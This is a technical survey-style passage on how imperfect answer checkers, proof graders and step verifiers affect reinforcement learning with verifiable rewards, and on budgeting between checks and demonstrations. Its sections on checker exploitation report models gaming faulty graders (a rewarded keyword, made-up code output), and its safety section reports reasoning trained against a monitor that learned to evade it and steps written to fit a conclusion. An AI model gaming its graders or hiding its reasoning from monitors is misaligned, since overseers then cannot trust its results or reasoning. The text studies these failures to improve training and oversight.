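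Repeating a check does not correct systematic errors. A program that rejects 0.5 because the stored answer is 1/2 will reject it every time. Adding a different checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which the errors of nine language-model judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. Diverse checks can also make up for the lower quality of each one. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), a small model's tests were individually worse than a much larger model's, but 100 of them together were better.

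### How often real checkers are wrong

Programs that compare answers by fixed rules rarely accept a wrong one, but they often reject right ones. For example, a program may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. They also rejected right answers more often when stronger models wrote them.

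Many of the checker's mistakes come from trivial formatting differences. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote stored answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. Real models don't produce these variants equally often, so the figures don't measure error rates in training.

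Xin also found that one checker systematically accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted an answer that was off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected it otherwise.

For targeted demonstrations, the most relevant figure is the share of rejected answers that are actually right. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. If the learner had obtained a demonstration for each rejected answer, nearly four in ten demonstrations would have gone to problems the model had already solved.

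Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs, because they cover only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a deliberate search found a wrong program that passed the tests. Ordinary mistakes get through less often. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and found that four were wrong. It also cites a 6.5% rate in a sample of 101 examples from LiveCodeBench.

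More tests can reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. In one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), added tests caught a wrong program, but they took so long to run that most correct programs failed too.

Language models used as judges recognise more equivalent answers, but they can be much too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. But one reward model in the survey was strict, accepting only 2% of wrong answers and rejecting 39% of right ones.

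### Does noise change the speed or the outcome?

In RLVR the verdicts are the training signal itself, so errors affect what the model learns. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors mathematically. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and b the probability that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns on average

J = 1 − a − b

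more reward than a wrong one. If p is the model's probability of answering a prompt wrongly, their simplified model of training gives

dp/dt = −η · J · p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, the model gets worse until it is always wrong. Random errors thus change the speed of learning but not its outcome, as long as J stays positive. The lenient judge has a J of about 0.50 and the rule-based checker about 0.90, so both should eventually train a perfect model if their errors are random.

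False rejections are especially harmful late in training. Training divides each update by the spread of rewards, which is small when the model is almost always right and the checker makes no false rejections. The few rejections then have a large effect. False rejections keep the spread from shrinking, so cutting a small error tenfold takes about ten times as many updates instead of about three times as many.

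Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial checker errors. But real training stops after a limited number of updates, so slower learning can still produce a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

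More computation may not recover the accuracy lost to checker errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on GSM8K with artificial errors in the checking and increased the number of attempts per prompt. The loss in accuracy persisted, and the benefit of extra attempts shrank quickly. False rejections did more harm than false acceptances, whereas the reverse was true on Python problems. Neither kind of random error therefore seems to be worse in general.

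### Experiments in which training tolerated errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short programming problems. Each time a problem came up, they inverted all the test results for the whole group of attempts with a fixed probability. The average score without errors was 0.890. It fell by less than one percentage point at error rates up to 20% and by about two points at 30%, then dropped sharply at 40%. At 20%, however, the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

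If the checker inverts every result in a group of attempts, it exactly reverses that group's update. If this happens with probability q, the average update before clipping (a limit on the size of updates) is 1 − 2q times the correct one, so at 20% it has the same direction and 60% of the strength. Errors in the results of individual attempts or tests can instead change the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, these errors lowered two models' best scores by three to five points.

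Tolerance of checker errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen model trained with inverted rewards for 40% of questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were inverted.

Some of the apparent tolerance for wrong rewards may reflect what a model learned before this training. In another study in the survey, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

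### When the stored answers are wrong

When the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one in the key every time the prompt comes up.

An earlier study found that training on only wrong answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined that study's data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. When they removed these, training on the rest gave 9% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on correct answers. That was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

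Zhu and Kang also corrected a sample of 600 database queries written by people, 62% of which contained errors. Five models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one. These errors depend on the question and aren't random, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that training tolerates random noise.

### When a model learns to exploit the checker

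In RLVR, a checker can do the most damage when it consistently accepts the same kind of wrong answer, because training reinforces whatever gets those answers accepted. Egashira and colleagues studied this on arithmetic problems by adding known errors to a checker. One version accepted any response that contained a certain keyword. According to Gupta and Joshi, one of the models solved 85.6% of problems after training with a correct checker, 64.3% after training with a checker that accepted one keyword, and 0.6% when the checker accepted a different keyword.

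The keywords had such different effects because the model used them in different ways. It put the first, a polite opening word, before mostly correct reasoning. It then earned full reward whether or not the answer was right, so the reward did little to improve its accuracy. The second keyword, the name of a programming language, led the model to write code and make up the output. The outcome depended largely on how often a pattern appeared before training and whether attempts containing it were right more or less often than average.

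The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training would go. In one comparison, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When the researchers limited these errors to one side, the checker made fewer mistakes, but training went worse because the rewards pushed the model towards answers that were consistently wrong in that direction.

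Systematic false rejections were less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. A model can't adapt this way if the checker rejects every answer on a subject, because it gets no useful feedback there.

Models also find errors in the checker that nobody put there deliberately. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language-model judge to recognise correct answers more accurately. The judge did better on a fixed test, but the model in training learned to produce patterns that the judge wrongly accepted. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar problem with a 4-billion-parameter judge, whose scores kept rising while the results of real tests fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests.

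The evidence on incomplete unit tests is mixed. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training after the researchers added problems with weak tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that accepting wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. These false acceptances did not become more common over 800 updates, and the programs looked like real attempts with no common trick. Gaps in the tests seem to matter most when the model can learn a general way to exploit them.

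Exploitation of the checker is less of a concern when a teacher writes the demonstrations. AutoTune uses the checker only to choose prompts, so it never directly rewards a wrong answer for passing the check. AutoTune.RL lacks this protection because it trains on attempts the checker accepts.

### Reducing the errors

One remedy is to use a second checker only on answers that the first one rejects. Huang and colleagues used an untuned language-model judge to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took about a quarter longer.

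The same arrangement could save demonstrations. The best judge in their fixed tests recovered 86% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. About one in six of the answers the rules rejected was right, so the judge must have accepted about 2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, the share of demonstrations that go to real failures in the earlier example would rise from 17% to about 59%, but about 2% of the real failures would become blind spots.

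Developers can also correct the rewards for known error rates, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* does, but this assumes the errors are random. Zhu and Kang tested a similar correction and several other improved training algorithms with half of the stored answers wrong, and none did better than the basic method.

Occasionally using an exact checker can help when a model exploits a faulty one. Egashira and colleagues found that using an exact checker at every tenth update largely fixed the milder failure, in which accuracy stops rising too early. They had to use it at every second update to prevent a collapse. Even then, the model usually kept the pattern that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

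## What is lost when the answer is checked but the reasoning is not?

AutoTune's exponential saving in demonstrations applies only to getting final answers right. Rajaraman and colleagues note that if a model must reproduce the teacher's whole trace on all but a fraction ε of prompts, the number of demonstrations needed returns to the order of d/ε. Even a perfect answer checker doesn't help, because it gives no information about the intermediate tokens.

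A variant of the interval problem shows how this happens. Prompts are again numbers from 0 to 1, and the teacher's trace has two tokens. The first token is 1 if the prompt falls inside an unknown interval covering 2% of the range, and 0 otherwise. The second token is the answer, which is always 0. A learner that always writes 0 passes every check, so checking never helps it find the interval. It may have to ask for demonstrations in 50 different places.

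However, a model can reason validly without reproducing one teacher's trace. On the cookie problem, it could work out that each batch gives each person 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 cookies, so four batches give 6. This is correct, but no step matches the written solution. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a correct derivation that scored only 1/3 because it validly skipped two of the reference solution's milestones. Comparison with a reference can also be too lenient. In another example, a solution misstated a rule but used the right numbers and passed all the benchmark's deterministic checks.

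The lower bound therefore does not settle how many demonstrations a learner needs to reason validly by any route. In the interval example, a wrong first token does no harm if the token is a matter of style, but if it is a factual claim, the model makes a false statement on 2% of prompts that no answer check will detect.

### How often do right answers come from wrong steps?

On school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues found that 3.5% to 19.8% of right answers came from solutions with wrong steps, depending on the training method. The share can be much higher on competition problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students examine solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with answer rewards. The models gave the right answer to 117 of 146 problems, but only about half of those 117 solutions were sound. On problems from the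 International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning. One common fault was to try a few cases, spot a pattern and assume it always holds.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found a lower rate in newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Part of the difference arises because Yeadon and colleagues counted only false statements, while Guo and colleagues also counted unjustified leaps. The labels are also uncertain, since human and AI reviewers agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

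The gap also varies between models. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of more than 5,000 human-graded proofs written by models, compared final-answer accuracy with accuracy when the proof must also be valid. Under the stricter standard, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for o3. A developer who sees only the answer scores can't tell how large this drop would be for their model.

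*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples of wrong arguments that reach right answers. In one, the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and writes the correct x = 73 in the next step. In another, the problem asks for m + n, and the model's wrong pair of numbers has the right sum because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 are both 29. Yeadon and colleagues list memorised answers, lucky guesses and errors that cancel out as possible causes.

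Lucky answers matter most in training on hard problems. Suppose a model guesses the right answer to any problem on 1% of attempts. If it solves a problem properly on 90% of attempts, about one accepted trace in 90 is a guess. If it solves the problem properly on only 1% of attempts, half of the accepted traces are guesses, and RLVR reinforces them as strongly as the sound ones.

### Training models on whole proofs

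Developers can't use answer rewards at all on problems that ask for a proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, add that models trained on such rewards often declare a proof valid despite obvious flaws. They therefore trained a model to judge proofs. Experts scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed. If the experts gave a proof the score s and the judging model predicted s′, it earned a reward of

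1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has the same weakness as an answer check, because the judging model could give a flawed proof the right score while listing errors that weren't there. To address this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the listed errors were real, and multiplied its score into the reward. The second model's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

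The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the quality of the self-assessment. The model therefore earns 0.24 for accurately describing the faults of a worthless proof, but nothing for presenting the same proof as perfect. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO with a long search in which it repeatedly checked and revised its proofs. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90.

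Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, show what each kind of feedback contributed to a model with 30 billion parameters. They measured answers and proofs separately after each stage of training:

| After training on | Right answers | Easier proofs | Harder proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
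| Demonstrations | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Answer rewards | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Proof rewards | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |

The demonstrations, which included examples of checking and repairing proofs, made the model's answers worse and its proofs better. Answer rewards then improved both, so rewarding answers can strengthen reasoning once a model has learned to write careful proofs. In the last stage, the score on harder proofs rose by 13 points while the answer score barely changed, so a developer who measured only answers would have seen almost no benefit. The proof reward may not explain the whole gain, because the model also practised repairing its failed proofs and trained again on rare successes.

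Li and colleagues say that proof rewards require more resources than answer checks and are easier to exploit. They replaced malformed or highly repetitive responses before grading so that the model couldn't earn rewards by causing grading errors.

A marking scheme can make grading easier for a small judge. In *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a large model wrote a scheme for each problem. One scheme gives 1 point for proving an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. A smaller model then used the schemes to grade attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, the benchmark used for the proof columns above, and 57% when it could use up to two million tokens per problem. The model still receives only one score per proof, so the credit assignment problem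 remains, but that score depends on the reasoning.

Model judges can miss the same errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than a gold medal required. During the search, the system accepted a proof only if two models, making 16 judgements in total, gave it full marks every time. The system and a separate jury of models each gave the final proofs about 32 points. The whole difference from the official score came from two problems, each of which received one point from the official graders.

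### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal proof languages such as Lean avoid this problem. A proof in Lean is written as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. This makes checking the reasoning about as mechanical as comparing an integer answer with the correct one.

A formal checker also accepts any valid proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed an average of about two thirds of each proof and asked models to fill the gaps. A model got full credit for any replacement that made the whole proof valid, even if it differed from the original.

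Developers can use such a proof checker in the same training loops as an answer checker. *OProver* (2026) describes a model that tries to prove theorems, reads the checker's error messages and tries again. The researchers add each verified proof to the training data, which contains 6.86 million of them. For reinforcement learning, they keep theorems that the model proves on some attempts but not others.

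Formal proofs also remove an obstacle to reducing the number of demonstrations needed, because a formal checker needs no stored answer and so also works on new theorems. Each new model can therefore train only on theorems that the earlier ones failed to prove, and the system can submit a proof from each model in turn until one passes. The exponential reduction in demonstrations then extends to the reasoning, again assuming that the class contains a perfect model.

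The problem itself must still be translated into a formal language, which can be difficult, as Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, so a careless translation of a problem that involves subtraction may be easier than the original, or false. Someone has to compare the two versions, but only once per problem, regardless of how many proofs are attempted.

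Checking an existing solution written in ordinary language takes more translation, because each step needs its own formal statement. *ProofGap* (2026) does this by turning steps of written solutions into separate Lean problems. Many other tasks, such as legal argument, have no agreed formal rules to translate into.

### Learning to find the first wrong step

For reasoning in ordinary language, the checker usually has to be a trained model, which may judge the conclusion instead of the argument. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the physics solutions, with and without showing them the correct answer. Seeing the answer raised the models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions, from 0.64 to 0.80. The share of flawed solutions they caught rose by 30 percentage points when the solution's final answer was wrong, but showed no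 sign of improving when it was right.

In a second test with seven of the models, the researchers left the solutions unchanged and supplied a false "correct" answer. When the false answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the share of these flawed solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. When it contradicted the right conclusion of a flawless solution, the share flagged was 58 points higher, and the models usually blamed a step in the middle. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A model grading a solution whose steps had been scrambled solved the problem itself, confirmed the answer and overlooked the disorder.

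The theory of learned step checkers assumes that each step can be judged from the problem and the steps before it. The verifier of Balcan and colleagues checks a solution step by step, and the first step it rejects is taken as the first error. It is trained on solutions in which an expert has marked the first error, if any. To find the first error correctly on all but a fraction ε of new solutions, it needs on the order of log|H|/ε labelled solutions for a finite class H of candidate verifiers, or d·log T/ε for a class of VC dimension d. Learning to write solutions from demonstrations has the same rates, so learning to check takes fewer examples only if the class of verifiers is simpler than the class of models that write solutions.

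This guarantee holds only for solutions like those in the training data, and it can fail when a model generates solutions until the verifier accepts one. Suppose a model can write only faulty solutions to some problem, and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of faulty solutions. After 100 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that the verifier has accepted at least one.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal: on most problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, however the model produced it. If the training data lists every correct solution to each problem, the number of problems needed still grows only with log|H|, because any solution not on the list must be wrong. With only one random correct solution per problem, the number can grow in proportion to |H|, because a solution missing from the data may be wrong or may be another correct one. The safe verifier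 therefore accepts only what every remaining candidate accepts.

### False acceptances, false rejections and weak models

A verifier that must never accept a wrong step may reject many correct ones. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that check solutions arriving in any order, with an expert revealing the first wrong step after each solution. It counts accepting a wrong step (a *soundness mistake*) separately from rejecting a correct one (a *completeness mistake*). If H is the set of candidate verifiers, a verifier that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most log₂|H| mistakes in total, while one that must never accept a wrong step can make |H| − 1.

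With 1,024 candidates, these limits are 10 and 1,023. Allowing the verifier even one or two soundness mistakes brings the limit far below 1,023. Their bound gives at most 44 mistakes in total if it may make one soundness mistake, and at most 18 if it may make two.

A wrongful rejection usually does less harm than a wrongful acceptance, because the model can propose another step. *Verify to Amplify* uses such retries to improve weak models. The system samples first steps from a model until the verifier accepts one, then does the same for the second step, and so on. If too many proposals fail, it outputs "I don't know". Retrying one step at a time avoids the multiplicative barrier. With a perfect verifier, a model that proposes a correct next step half the time needs about 40 proposals for a 20-step solution. The system can also combine several models, such as one that is good at calculus and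 another that is good at induction, as long as at least one model has a reasonable chance of getting any given step right.

The proof bounds the system's errors separately. Soundness mistakes determine how often it returns an incorrect solution, while completeness mistakes only add to how often it returns no solution. The verifier must reject useless steps as well as false ones, since a model could otherwise write true statements forever without getting closer to a solution.

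The verifier also has to train on solutions shaped by its own decisions. If it wrongly rejects a good step, the model may then propose something that never appears in transcripts made with a perfect verifier. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a verifier trained on m such transcripts either rejects correct steps at a constant rate or accepts wrong solutions at a rate of order d/m. Training the verifier on its own interactions with the model reduces the rate of wrong solutions to 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and m = 10,000, that is roughly 0.01% instead of 1%.

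These methods still need an expert to find the first wrong step, unless each problem has so few correct solutions that a complete list of them can replace the expert. Grading steps still takes work, but one trained verifier can then check many later solutions.

### Does supervising the steps make a model safer?

Readable reasoning matters for safety as well as accuracy. If a model writes out its reasoning, a person or another model can look for signs of misbehaviour that the result would not reveal. Lightman and colleagues argued that grading each step helps with this because it rewards a process that people have endorsed, while outcome supervision may reward any process that gets the right result. Yeadon and colleagues liken a right answer that hides an error to reward hacking. In both cases the output is acceptable but the process isn't, so checking only outputs would miss the problem.

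The main objection to rewarding good-looking steps is that it may change what a model writes more than how it reaches its answer. Suppose a coding model writes in its reasoning that it will pass the tests by recognising the test inputs. If a step grader penalises that statement, training may teach the model to stop cheating, or only to stop mentioning it. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor led to reasoning that evaded it. They also cite earlier work showing that written reasoning need not reflect the computation behind an answer.

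Models can write steps to fit a conclusion. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave models a student's wrong answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. In one case, the model correctly derived 18 and then arbitrarily changed the calculation to reach the required 36. The model was instructed to reach that answer, so the example doesn't show how often models do this unprompted. The experiment by Palandye and colleagues is closer to ordinary training. Their reward for matching steps raised accuracy, but fewer of the traces were logically sound.

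The force of the objection probably depends on whether the model needs the written steps. In the parity experiments, models could answer reliably only by writing out the running parity. On an easy problem, a model may settle on the answer first and then write steps that played no part in reaching it. Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, MonitorBench, whose results fit this explanation. Monitoring worked less well when a planted hint mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the reasoning.

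Supervising a model's reasoning steps can conflict with monitoring them, because rewards that discourage bad reasoning also make good-looking reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing. A developer can reduce this conflict by grading only the argument the model submits and leaving its earlier working ungraded for monitors to read. Grading the submitted argument is enough for a mathematical proof, which is valid however the model found it, but a valid argument for an action doesn't show why the model took that action.

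## How should a budget be divided between checks and demonstrations?

An answer checker can exponentially reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the developer still has to pay to generate and check answers. Let r be the price of generating and checking one answer, divided by the price of one demonstration. If generating and checking an answer costs one cent and a demonstration costs $10, r is 0.001.

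### The price of finding a failure

Suppose the model gets a share e of prompts wrong and learns only from demonstrations on those prompts. A developer without a checker buys demonstrations for random prompts, and needs 1/e of them on average to get a useful one. A developer with a checker needs 1/e checks to find a failure, and then one demonstration. If a demonstration costs 1, the useful one costs 1/e without the checker and 1 + r/e with it. The checker therefore makes it cheaper by a factor of

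(1/e) / (1 + r/e) = 1 / (e + r).

With r = 0.001, this factor is about 20 when the model fails on 5% of prompts and 500 when it fails on 0.1%. When the model fails on half of prompts, the factor is only 2, because half of the prompts chosen at random would be failures anyway.

The best share of the budget to spend on checks is r/(e + r), where e is the model's error, so it rises as the model improves. At r = 0.001, the share is 2% when the error is 5%, 50% when it is 0.1% and 91% when it is 0.01%. Once the error is below r, the developer spends more on checks than on demonstrations, and a discount on attempts saves more than an equal discount on demonstrations.

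The total cost can't fall by more than a factor of 1/r, however accurate the model becomes. In the table below, a model starts with an error of 10%, and each useful demonstration removes 1% of the remaining error. A check again costs a thousandth as much as a demonstration.

| Target error | Demonstrations without a checker | Demonstrations with a checker | Cost of the checks, in demonstrations | Total cost falls by |
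|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 230 | 9 | 38 times |
| 0.1% | 99,000 | 461 | 99 | 177 times |
| 0.01% | 999,000 | 691 | 999 | 591 times |

With a checker, each tenfold reduction in error requires 230 more demonstrations and about ten times as much spending on checks. Using a checker exponentially reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but the money it saves levels off at a factor of 1,000.

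These figures are illustrations, not published results. They assume a perfect checker. If the checker rejected some correct answers, some of the demonstrations would be wasted. The figures also assume that demonstrations on solved prompts are useless, although AutoTune needs some of these demonstrations to keep its vote stable.

### AutoTune's worst case

AutoTune's guarantee requires far more checks than this simple search for failures, because its proof multiplies the number of prompts for one round of training by about k^(3/2)/ε, where k is the number of rounds.

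The rough accounting used earlier, with all constants set to one, shows what this could cost at ε = 0.001. AutoTune takes 61 rounds and 338d demonstrations, compared with 6,908d without a checker, so it saves about 6,570d. Each round trains on about 5.5d prompts and 61^(3/2) is about 476, so the proof asks for

476 × 1,000 × 5.5d ≈ 2.6 million × d

prompts. At one check per prompt, the checks cost less than the demonstrations they save only if r is below about 1/400. If a demonstration costs $10, an attempt and its check must cost less than 2.5 cents.

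This is also an illustration, and the threshold depends heavily on details such as how many answers are paid for and how many rounds there are. Paying separately for each earlier model's answer, about 30 per prompt on average, lowers the threshold to about 1/12,000. Rajaraman and colleagues define the number of rounds with an unspecified large constant. Even a constant of one gives 111 rounds, which lowers the threshold at one check per prompt to about 1/1,000.

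The actual cost may be much lower, because the proof has to cover rounds in which the filter rejects almost every prompt, and other rounds can stop early. Still, needing exponentially fewer demonstrations doesn't guarantee that AutoTune is cheaper than buying demonstrations at random.

### What demonstrations and attempts cost

Solutions by human experts are expensive. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares the cost of solving problems with language models and with people, estimates that an expert solves about five MATH-500 problems an hour, at a cost of about $50, or $10 per problem. AIME competition problems also take about 12 minutes each. These estimates are for finding the answer, so a complete written trace would probably cost more.

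Step labels can cost nearly as much as solutions, because developers pay several people to judge the same trace. For the logic problems in *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models, three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If only two gave an answer, the researchers hired another. If each of the three earned $20 an hour, the top of the range that *Cost-of-Pass* gives for simple freelance work, and took six minutes, labeling one solution would cost $6.

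Demonstrations are far cheaper when a model writes them. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of legal reasoning, lists prices per million output tokens of $25 for Opus, $15 for Kimi, $3.48 for DeepSeek and $0.50 for Gemma. A 10,000-token trace would cost 25 cents from Opus and about 3.5 cents from DeepSeek. Developers who run the model on their own hardware may pay less, because these prices include the provider's margin.

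Targeting demonstrations has less benefit when they are cheap. The next table assumes that each 10,000-token attempt by the student costs half a cent, at Gemma's price, and that comparing the answer with a stored one costs nothing. The last two columns give the factor 1/(e + r).

| Teacher | Price of a demonstration | r | Saving at 5% error | Saving at 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | $10 | 0.0005 | 20 times | 667 times |
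| Opus | $0.25 | 0.02 | 14 times | 48 times |
| DeepSeek | $0.035 | 0.14 | 5 times | 7 times |

When the student gets 5% of prompts wrong, even DeepSeek's cheap demonstrations are worth reserving for the prompts it fails. But each demonstration costs only seven times as much as a student's attempt, so the saving hardly grows as the student improves further. If the student were as large as its teacher and wrote traces of the same length, this cost ratio, r, would be close to 1. The developer might then buy a demonstration for every prompt and skip the checks.

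A laboratory whose own model is the best available can't use this shortcut. It has to pay people to write demonstrations for the prompts its model can't solve, where the exponential reduction helps most.

Attempts cost much more when a model works as an agent. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize predicts that a single attempt will soon take half a million tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that is $7.50 per attempt, $480 for a group of 64 attempts, and $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize builds RL tasks, so its claim that cheap ones waste compute is also a sales argument. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated $0.10 to $1 for a long attempt, though a reader replied that the total was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

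Human demonstrations of such tasks are also expensive, so r may still be small. If an engineer charged $500 for a demonstration that took a day, and an attempt cost $7.50, r would be 0.015 and targeting could cut costs by at most a factor of 67.

### When the checker is the main expense

The calculations so far assume that the developer can already check the answer to every prompt. That is often true in mathematics, because competitions publish their answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system, collected problems from websites and changed the questions to make the answers easy to compare. If an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the problem to ask for a + b + c. The resulting dataset has 17,000 prompts with integer answers.

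For other tasks, someone has to build the checker. In an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers about the market for reinforcement learning tasks, each of which consists of a prompt and a grader. Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Exclusive use makes a contract four to five times as expensive.

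Many tasks also need a simulated website or program for the model to work in. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, it would add between $67 and $1,000 to the price of each.

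These costs can eliminate the saving from targeting. If making one new prompt checkable costs b demonstrations, finding a failure takes 1/e newly built tasks as well as 1/e checks, and the factor becomes

1 / (e + r + b).

Suppose a task costs $1,000 to build and an expert could demonstrate it for $500. Then b is 2, and searching for failures more than doubles the cost of each useful demonstration. Checks can also be this expensive in mathematics. If the developer writes new problems and pays an expert $10 to find each answer, the check has cost as much as a demonstration before the model attempts the problem.

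The expense matters less if the developer needs the tasks for reinforcement learning anyway. Mechanize assumes 64 attempts at each task in each of five runs. Spread over those 320 attempts, a task costing $200 to $2,000 adds $0.63 to $6.25 per attempt, which is less than the $7.50 it costs to generate the attempt.

Buying demonstrations makes sense when good traces are easier to get than a reliable grader. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the same about supervised fine-tuning, which needs only one good trace per task and no grader.

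Automation may lower the cost of building checkers. *The Training Grounds* (2026), an overview of training environments for agents, cites AutoEnv, a system in which language models write environments for about $4 each. Such an environment is useful only if its grader is reliable, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. One founder said that achieving this takes many rounds of revision.

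### Filtering prompts by success rate

Most developers who select prompts by success rate do so to save computation in RLVR. They usually look for prompts the model sometimes solves, whereas a developer buying demonstrations looks for prompts the model fails to solve.

RLVR needs attempts with different rewards. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

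DAPO makes 16 attempts at each prompt, drops the prompts where every attempt gets the same result, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch. The researchers added this filter last, after several other improvements to the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%. The model generated more attempts per update but needed fewer updates, so training took about as long as without the filter.

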